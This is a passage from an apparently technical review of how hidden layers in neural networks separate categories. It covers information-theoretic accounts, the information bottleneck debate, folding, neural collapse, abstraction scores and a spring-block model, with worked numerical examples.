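Alain and Bengio attributed the better results of probes on later layers to information that is easier to use. Splitting the loss makes this explanation exact. The average loss of a linear probe on any layer is the remaining uncertainty, H[Y|R], plus the probe's decoding error. H[Y|R] can only stay the same or rise from one layer to the next, so if the probe's loss falls, the whole improvement must come from easier decoding. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) notes that as successive layers make the input more compatible with the target, they risk losing relevant information.

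*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) turns this idea into a measure by counting only the information that a restricted set of predictors can extract. For example, an encrypted text and its original have the same mutual information with any label, but the label is far easier to predict from the original, so decryption increases usable information. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) applies the idea to network layers by subtracting the cross-entropy loss of a separately trained decoder from H[Y]. The result never exceeds the mutual information, but it can grow from layer to layer. If a decoder has a loss of 0.69 on ten equally frequent categories, the usable information is 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61 nats.

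The coding argument applies to the last hidden layer. Earlier layers must preserve the information that the last one needs, but they can do so with any geometry. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal note that their equations can describe any intermediate layer, but the equations do not explain why training should optimize that layer's geometry. The gradual rise of categorical effects over layers is an experimental finding. In 2021, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal gave a reason to expect some increase, since the input is not categorical and the decision layer has to be, but this does not determine how the increase is spread across the layers in between.

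Adding noise to every layer does not produce a gradual rise either. In a chain of layers with one unit each and weak, independent noise, each layer adds an error with variance 1/F_ℓ to any estimate of x, where F_ℓ is the layer's sensitivity when only its own noise counts. These variances add up, so the coding cost is the sum over layers of half the average of F_cat/F_ℓ. If every layer is under the same constraint, the same sensitivity minimizes every term, and the best network is equally warped in every layer. A gradual rise therefore needs another cause, such as a limit on how far one layer can reshape the space, which layer-by-layer models are meant to capture.

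The formula for the coding cost does not include the number of layers, so the best code for the last hidden layer is the same in a 3-layer network and a 15-layer one, provided that both can reach it. On this theory, extra layers improve the final geometry only when a shallower network cannot compute the best code or does not learn it in training.

### The information bottleneck

A better-known theory also explains hidden layers through mutual information, and makes a stronger claim about what they discard. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced, looks for the representation R that minimizes

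I[S,R] − β I[Y,R].

Such a representation keeps the necessary information about the category and as little as possible about the input, and β sets the balance between the two. The average cross-entropy loss has no term for I[S,R], so the coding cost of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal corresponds to the limit of very large β. The logarithmic constraint in their derivation is a bottleneck constraint and leads to F_code = β F_cat.

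Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, applied the theory to deep networks. They plotted each layer T in an "information plane", whose axes are the layer's information about the input X, I[X,T], and its information about the category Y, I[T,Y]. By the data-processing inequality, neither can increase from one layer to the next. They saw two phases of training. The layers first gained information about the category, then, in a longer phase, lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression helps networks generalize.

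Saxe and colleagues soon challenged the second phase. As *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) recounts, they found compression in networks with tanh activation functions but not in ReLU networks, which still generalized well. A more basic problem is that the information a layer carries about the input, I[X,T], is often not a meaningful quantity in an ordinary network. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in a noiseless network with an activation function such as tanh or the sigmoid, I[X,T] is infinite for continuous inputs. For discrete inputs it is constant regardless of the weights, because a layer can encode every detail of the input in arbitrarily fine differences between activations.

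Many studies obtained finite estimates of mutual information by sorting activations into bins. These estimates fall when items move close enough to share a bin, so they partly measure clustering. Geiger (2020) reviewed this literature in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and concluded that the compression in information planes is often geometric. He also warned that the estimates need not obey the data-processing inequality, even though true mutual information does.

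The choice of estimator helps explain why the experiments disagree. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which defends the theory, lists several studies that observed compression, including some of ReLU networks on MNIST and one of a ResNet on ImageNet. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also supports the theory, but notes that the values depend heavily on the estimation method. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression after the fitting phase in an MNIST classifier.

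One way around the problem is to restrict activations to a finite set of values, which makes the information finite. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, did this by rounding activations. On a small artificial task, hidden layers compressed with tanh but not with ReLU, while a ReLU network on MNIST showed a little compression. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, argue that finite values are not enough. Eight units with 8-bit activations have about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, too many to estimate how often each occurs from a data set of ordinary size. The estimated information then approaches the logarithm of the number of images, regardless of what the network computes.

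Nothnagel and Geiger therefore used units that output only 0 or 1, and analysed mostly layers of up to ten units, for which 10,000 test images are enough. They trained 375 networks on four data sets. By the end of training, most had lost at least a quarter of their peak information about the input. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, roughly what it would need to give each digit its own single pattern. But compression did not consistently go with accuracy, as the rank correlation between information about the input and test accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86 across groups of networks. One reason is that a layer can lose information either by discarding irrelevant detail or by failing to learn the task.

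Low information about the input does not imply tight categories either. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026), Adilova, Petzka and colleagues trained about 500 networks with noisy activations, including MLPs on Fashion-MNIST. They compared the information about the input in one late layer with the relative variance, which is the variance within categories divided by the squared distance between category means. Layers with tighter categories tended to carry more information. The rank correlation between information and relative variance was −0.75 on training data in networks that learned how much noise to add, and −0.46 in networks with dropout. In some sets of dropout networks trained with different settings, the correlation was positive.

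Adilova and colleagues use a simple model in which each item's representation is its category's centre plus some scatter and some noise. Reducing the scatter or increasing the noise lowers the information about the input, but only reducing the scatter makes the categories tighter. If a network reduces both, its categories can become more compact while it retains more information about each input. The tightening of categories in the later layers of an MLP therefore doesn't measure how much information about the image those layers have lost.

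## Mathematical models of what each added layer does

The Fisher-information argument explains the geometry of the last hidden layer, but not how much each earlier layer contributes to category separation. Other models describe each layer as a fold in the data, a linear map that shrinks some directions, a step towards consistent concept directions, or a spring in a chain. Their predictions differ most on what happens to a given layer when the network gets deeper.

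### Folding the data into unused dimensions

Only the activation function can make categories more linearly separable, and *Origami in N dimensions* (Keup and Helias, 2022) describes how ReLU units do this. The inputs for which a unit's sum is zero form a flat surface. The unit leaves points on one side of this surface in place and presses points on the other side onto it. If the data already fill every dimension of the layer, the unit cannot move an interior point without also flattening everything farther out, so a category surrounded by another is hard to separate. If the layer has unoccupied dimensions, the unit can fold the data into one of them without merging any points.

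Suppose the input is a single number x. Category A has values between −1 and 1, and category B has values between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. No single threshold on x separates them. Two units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), bend the number line at zero into two arms at a right angle. For example, 1.5 moves to (1.5, 0) and −1.5 to (0, 1.5). Category A is now around the corner and category B is at the ends of the arms, so the line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates them.

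Adding more one-unit layers cannot replace a second unit. A one-unit layer computes ReLU(wx + b), which either never falls or never rises as x grows. A chain of these layers has the same property, so a threshold on its output can split the number line at only one point, however long the chain is.

The fold separates the categories without making them compact. The items at −2 and 2 both belong to B, but the fold only reduces the distance between them from 4 to 2.83, and it doesn't change distances along each arm. Folding can therefore explain why linear probes improve over the first layers, but not why categories keep getting more compact in later layers.

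Keup and Helias also trained a layer of three units on a disc surrounded by a ring. A plane in the folded space separated the whole disc from 96.8% of the ring. They estimate that the same problem in N dimensions needs about N + 1 units in one layer. With only two units per layer, the one method they found needs many layers (seven in their example), each of which cuts a slice off the ring and pushes it aside. In three dimensions, the cuts would have to spiral around the inner category like the peel of an orange. They have not proved that networks without spare dimensions are always this inefficient, because a proof would need assumptions about realistic data. Zhang and colleagues used random matrix theory to show that enlarging a network raises the probability that a hidden layer increases linear separability, which supports the general idea that spare dimensions help.

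Depth still helps a wide network because each layer folds what earlier layers have already folded, so the number of creases can grow exponentially with the number of folds.

To test the idea, Keup and Helias trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 100 units to name poker hands from the suits and ranks of five cards. A linear classifier does little better than chance on this task. One trained network correctly classified every training example of seven of the ten hand types. The activations varied along many more directions after the ReLU than before it, as folding requires.

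Single units gave further evidence of folding. A useful fold has its crease inside one category, so that category's items should form two peaks, one on each side of the crease, with few items near it. Trained units had such two-peaked distributions more often than random ones. Silencing ten units with pronounced peaks reduced accuracy much more than silencing ten others. However, the angle between a unit's weights and the data, which should also reveal folding, did not differ between the two groups. The input values are also discrete, which can produce several peaks without any folding.

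The width condition depends on how many dimensions the data occupy, not on the number of input values. A layer of 256 units can fold images with 3,072 pixel values if the images vary along fewer than 256 dimensions. The model also predicts that the number of occupied dimensions grows as long as the network is folding. This agrees with the numerical rank of trained MLPs, which rises over the first layers and then falls.

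### Linear layers that tighten categories at a constant rate

Once the categories are linearly separable, a layer can tighten them without an activation function. Wang, Li and colleagues work out how in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, for networks that consist only of linear layers. They score a layer by

C = Tr(SS_w) / Tr(SS_b),

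which is separation fuzziness without the matrix inverse.

The theory assumes that the training items have a length of about 1, are nearly at right angles to one another, and each have at least as many input values as there are items. It also assumes that the trained network fits the labels with the smallest possible overall map and spreads the map's strength evenly over its L layers. In all directions irrelevant to the categories, each layer multiplies distances by roughly the same small number ε.

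A constant rate follows from these assumptions. The mean of n perpendicular items of length 1 has a length of 1/√n, and the network must turn it into an output of length 1. It therefore has to stretch the category directions by √n in total, or by n^(1/(2L)) in each layer. Differences between items of the same category lie in the other directions, which each layer multiplies by ε. Variances change with the square of distances, so every layer multiplies C by about

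ε² / n^(1/L).

With 100 items per category and ε = 0.3, the factor is 0.036 in a 5-layer network, 0.057 in a 10-layer network and 0.071 in a 20-layer network. Each layer has a slightly smaller effect in a deeper network, but the combined effect of all the layers is far larger.

The size of ε depends on the initial weights. Wang and colleagues prove that if the items are perpendicular and each weight matrix starts as a rotation multiplied by a small number, then ε equals that number. Training enlarges the category directions and leaves almost all the irrelevant directions at their starting strength. In this model, categories become compact relative to the distances between them mainly because the network amplifies those distances.

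The researchers checked the theorem with 30 artificial items in three categories. In 6-layer linear networks, C fell within the predicted bounds for three sizes of initial weights. A 10-layer MLP with ReLU units approximately followed the same pattern. The researchers then added linear layers to a 2-layer ReLU network trained on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. C fell by about the same factor per layer at every depth, so the deeper networks ended with tighter categories. Test accuracy also improved as the total number of layers grew from 3 to 9, whether the added layers were linear or had ReLU units.

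CIFAR-10 breaks the theory's assumptions because it has 50,000 training images with only 3,072 values each. The result on images therefore resembles the theorem but does not follow from it. The model is most plausible for the later layers of an MLP, where earlier layers have already made the categories separable.

### Cheaper arrangements than neural collapse

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, prove that full neural collapse in every late layer usually does not have the lowest loss, even though it seems the natural end point if layers keep tightening categories and spreading their means apart. They model the last L layers of a ReLU network and let the representations that enter these layers take any values. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the size of these representations and of every weight matrix.

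The penalty favours arrangements that use few directions. When a signal of strength s passes through L matrices, the penalty is smallest if each matrix has a strength of s^(1/L), which adds s^(2/L) per matrix. With two matrices, one direction of strength 4 and four directions of strength 1 both add 4 per matrix. With ten matrices, the single strong direction adds only 1.3 per matrix, while the four weak ones still add 4. In a deep network, the penalty per matrix is therefore close to the number of directions used.

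For ten categories, Súkeník and colleagues construct an arrangement with five directions instead of ten. Each category activates a different pair of five units, such as units 1 and 2 or units 1 and 3, and there are exactly ten such pairs. The means of two categories have a cosine of 0.5 if the categories share a unit and 0 otherwise, so the angles are unequal. The ReLU function in the last hidden layer then expands the five directions to the ten that the output layer needs to give every category its own score.

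This arrangement has a lower loss than collapse if there are at least three layers and ten categories, or at least four layers and six categories. With two categories or two layers, collapse is optimal. In every optimal solution, the items of each category still coincide in the last layer, so only the even spacing of the means is suboptimal.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, strong weight penalties, high learning rates and narrow layers led to solutions with few directions. The opposite settings led to more directions and often to ordinary neural collapse. Wide layers may explain why Parker and colleagues, whose MLPs had 4,096 units per layer, saw the angles between category means approach the ideal of neural collapse.

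Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extend the result to the cross-entropy loss. They argue that training often ends in collapse anyway because collapsed solutions are more common in the loss landscape than other solutions. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, remove the weight penalty and still find that depth favours solutions with few directions. Adding layers shrinks the set of starting points from which training reaches collapse, while widening randomly initialized networks enlarges it. The type of network also matters. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for two architectures with skip connections.

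### The abstraction score

A layer can separate categories perfectly and still encode the difference between them inconsistently. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study this consistency in data with two concepts, shape and colour, which give four categories: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Subtracting the mean representation of the red circles from that of the red squares gives the direction that encodes shape among red items. The same subtraction for the blue items gives a second direction, and the abstraction score α is the cosine similarity between the two directions.

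If the four means form a rectangle, with shape along one side and colour along the other, α is 1. If they have equal lengths and point in mutually perpendicular directions, α is 0. Yet once the overall mean is subtracted, this second arrangement is spread as evenly as neural collapse requires. The four categories can therefore be maximally separated with no abstraction.

Abstraction matters when a probe has to work in a new context. If a probe learns to tell squares from circles on red items only, its error on blue items is approximately

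error ≈ Φ(−α · d / (2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the distance between the two blue means, and σ is the standard deviation of the blue items along the probe's direction. When d is four times σ, the error is 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5 and 50% for α = 0.

The difference between squares and circles has a part that is the same for both colours, with squared length S, and a part that changes sign with colour, with squared length N. If the two parts are perpendicular, then

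α = (S − N) / (S + N), and arctanh α = ½ ln(S/N).

Yang and colleagues analyse linear networks with L hidden layers, trained on squared error. They assume that the two parts are perpendicular in both the inputs and the targets, that the output weights are always the best ones for the current representation, and that all hidden layers amplify a given part equally. Each layer then multiplies S/N by the same factor, so arctanh α changes by equal steps:

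arctanh α_ℓ = (1 − ℓ/L) · arctanh α_input + (ℓ/L) · arctanh α_L.

At the end of training, the score of the last hidden layer is given by

arctanh α_L = (arctanh α_input + L · arctanh α_target) / (L + 1).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the final score of every layer:

arctanh α_ℓ = (1 − ℓ/(L + 1)) · arctanh α_input + (ℓ/(L + 1)) · arctanh α_target.

The L hidden layers and the output layer divide the path from the inputs to the targets into L + 1 equal steps. The final score of layer ℓ depends on its position only through the fraction ℓ/(L + 1).

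For example, if the inputs score 0.2 and the targets 0.9, their arctanh values are 0.203 and 1.472. With one hidden layer, the final value is halfway between them, at 0.837, which gives a score of 0.68.

| Layer position | 1 hidden layer | 3 hidden layers | 8 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 2 | – | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 3 | – | 0.82 | 0.56 |
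| 6 | – | – | 0.78 |
| 8 | – | – | 0.87 |

Adding layers raises the score of the last hidden layer from 0.68 to 0.82 and then 0.87, a smaller gain each time, but lowers the score of any given layer. Layer 3 scores 0.82 when it is the last hidden layer and 0.56 when five more follow it. These two values would be equal on a curve fixed by absolute position, such as the master curve for the GDV. Here, layers at the same relative position have equal scores, such as layer 1 of 1 and layer 2 of 3.

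Depth raises abstraction only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. A network with one output for shape and another for colour has targets with an abstraction score of 1. An ordinary classifier with a separate output for each of the four combinations of shape and colour has targets with a score of 0. If the inputs to this classifier score 0.2, the formula gives 0.05 for the last of three hidden layers. Abstraction would therefore fall from layer to layer even as the four categories separate.

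The formula describes the end of training. Yang and colleagues show that the score in networks with one hidden layer can rise above its final value during training and then fall back. Smaller initial weights make this peak higher and longer, so a network may look more abstract than the formula predicts if training stops early.

### Tests of abstraction in nonlinear networks and the brain

Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets on computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres with varying backgrounds, sizes and orientations. The networks had 2, 4, 6 or 8 blocks of layers, with 20 random starts for each depth. The abstraction of shape in the last layer increased with the number of blocks, and in the 8-block network it also increased from layer to layer. These tests confirm the direction of both effects but not the arctanh formula, which Yang and colleagues checked only in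 simulated linear networks.

Shape abstraction also tended to increase over the 24 blocks of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. This fits the trend, although the theory's supervised targets have no direct counterpart in such a network.

The brain data are public recordings from two areas of the macaque visual pathway, V4 and the later inferior temporal cortex. The four categories, boats, tables, fruits and animals, differ in two concepts, natural or artificial and limbed or limbless. With 88 recording sites from each area, the abstraction score was 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex for both concepts. Probes trained on a concept in one context and tested in the other were right 60% and 66% of the time with the inferior temporal cortex, and 37% and 39% with V4. Accuracy below 50% means that the directions in V4 tended to point the opposite way in the new context.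 The comparison covers two areas, two monkeys and four categories, and one monkey contributed only 18 of the V4 sites. It supports an increase in abstraction along the pathway but cannot show whether absolute or relative position matters.

Activation functions reduce abstraction. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that a leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero) or a sigmoid-like error function multiplies the abstraction score by a factor between 0 and 1. To test this in transformers, they replaced the activation function in a single block with one that returns its input unchanged. In DINOv3, shape abstraction rose or stayed the same in every layer.

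A repeat of the test in the last block of Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, used 18 concepts, each a translation of words from one language to another. The average score rose from 0.207 to 0.242, with an increase for every concept. Probe accuracy on new word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%.

The activation function also changes what the network learns. In a linear network, perfectly abstract targets lead to perfect abstraction whatever the inputs. In a ReLU network, they do so only if the inputs' score is at least 0, and strongly inconsistent inputs can push the final score towards −1. The activation function makes folding possible but also weakens the consistency of concept directions, so a layer can improve linear separability while lowering abstraction.

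### Layers as springs with friction

The linear models predict equal progress in every layer, but many trained networks do not show it. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, explain the differences with a mechanical analogy instead of a derivation from the weights. They score layer ℓ by D_ℓ, the logarithm of the ratio C used by Wang and colleagues, and plot D_ℓ against ℓ. The drop in D_ℓ from one layer to the next is that layer's contribution.

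The analogy is a row of blocks joined by springs. The left end is attached to a wall, which represents the input, and a force pulls the right end to a fixed distance, which represents the training target. Each spring's extension represents one layer's contribution. Friction on the sliding blocks represents the network's nonlinearity, and random shaking represents the randomness of training.

Take three blocks and four springs of stiffness 1, stretched to a total extension of 12:

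| Conditions | Extension of springs 1 to 4 | Layers that do most of the separating |
|---|---|---|
| No friction, no shaking | 3, 3, 3, 3 | All equally |
| Friction of 1, no shaking | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | Late layers |
| Strong shaking, friction of 1 to the right and 2 to the left | 3.75, 3.25, 2.75, 2.25 | Early layers |

Without shaking, a block stops once the spring on its right pulls no more than 1 harder than the spring on its left. Each spring therefore ends up 1 longer than the one to its left, and little of the pull reaches the blocks near the wall. Shaking moves blocks in both directions. If friction to the left is larger, blocks slip right more easily. On average this acts like a push of 0.5 to the right, so each spring ends up 0.5 shorter than the one to its left.

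Shi and colleagues justify the unequal friction by arguing that noise such as dropout accumulates from layer to layer, so the gradients are noisiest in the last layers. Similarly, a slow, steady pull on a folding ruler mostly extends the outer segments, while a jerky pull spreads the extension over all of them.

They then mapped how real MLPs behave on MNIST as nonlinearity and noise vary. They varied nonlinearity through the slope of a leaky ReLU, from 1 (a linear network) to 0 (an ordinary ReLU). They increased noise in four separate ways: corrupting labels and pixels, raising the learning rate, raising the dropout rate, or using smaller batches. All four gave the same map. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the late layers did most of the separating, while with weak nonlinearity and much noise, the early layers did. In a band between these regions, all layers contributed equally,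 as in the law of equi-separation. The pattern also appeared on Fashion-MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and in convolutional networks.

Test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed equally to separating the classes. In one example, a learning rate of 0.0001 gave 91.9% accuracy, with most of the separation in the late layers. Raising the rate to 0.001 spread the separation across all layers and gave 92.5%, and raising it to 0.01 concentrated the separation in the early layers and gave 90.0%. In another example, a trained convolutional network separated the MNIST classes mostly in its late layers. Resuming training with 5% dropout evened out the layers' contributions and raised accuracy. Raising dropout to 30% moved most of the separation to the early layers and lowered accuracy.

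Shi and colleagues connect this result to energy. For a given total extension, the springs store the least energy when they all extend equally (18 units of energy in the example, compared with 20.5 when friction alone acts). The theory doesn't derive errors on new images from stored energy, so the link between them remains a correlation. The correlation was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the best networks trained with a varying learning rate did slightly more of the separating in their late layers. The MNIST accuracies are also well below the 97% that an MLP with one hidden layer can reach, so the correlation may not hold in networks trained for high accuracy.

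In a 20-layer MLP, separation stopped improving and even worsened between layers 14 and 18. When Shi and colleagues removed the layers after the 13th and trained a new output layer, the network reached 89.6% accuracy, and retraining all its layers raised this to 90.1%. In the spring model, strong shaking makes each spring shorter than the one before it, so in a long enough chain the formula gives the last springs negative extensions, the counterpart of such layers.

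### Where the models and measurements disagree

The models make different predictions about layer 3 of a network when more layers follow it:

| Model | Predicted change in layer 3 |
|---|---|
| Folding | None specified |
| Deep linear network | Slightly less compact |
| Abstraction score | Closer to the input's score |
| Springs without friction | Smaller share of the total separation |

In the frictionless chain, block ℓ covers the fraction ℓ/(L + 1) of the total distance. The abstraction formula has the same fraction because both models fix the two ends and divide the distance evenly. The master curve of Schilling and colleagues contradicts the spring model on this point, since layer 3 had the same GDV whether or not more layers followed. Results from linear probes and the nearest-mean rule also contradict it, because the layer where categories became separable hardly moved as MLPs grew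 deeper. These measurements do not contradict the abstraction formula, because a layer's separation can stay the same while the directions of its concepts change. Testing the formula would require abstraction scores for the same layer in networks of different depths.

The deep linear model comes closest to the master curve, because its factor per layer changes little with depth. It conflicts with He and Su's result on Fashion-MNIST, where 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than 8-layer ones. A constant factor also does not fit the MLPs of Parker and colleagues, in which variation within categories fell over the first layers and then hardly changed. The spring model allows this pattern if noise is strong.

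The spring model can produce curves that bend upwards or downwards, so a single curve is a weak test of it. Its formulas make the extensions rise or fall steadily along the chain, so it cannot easily produce a curve that bends both ways. The GDV on CIFAR-10 follows such a curve, staying level, then improving quickly, then improving more slowly. Folding explains the level phase better, since the first layers could make the categories separable without making them compact. Changing the noise and observing the curve is a stricter test of the spring model, which passed this test with dropout.

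According to Shi and colleagues, the learning rate is one of the settings that determine whether all layers contribute equally. He and Su kept the learning rate that best fitted the law of equi-separation, so in effect they chose networks from the middle of the phase diagram. Networks whose separation levels off early may be of the same kind but trained with more noise. Researchers could test this by computing both the GDV and separation fuzziness across the diagram.
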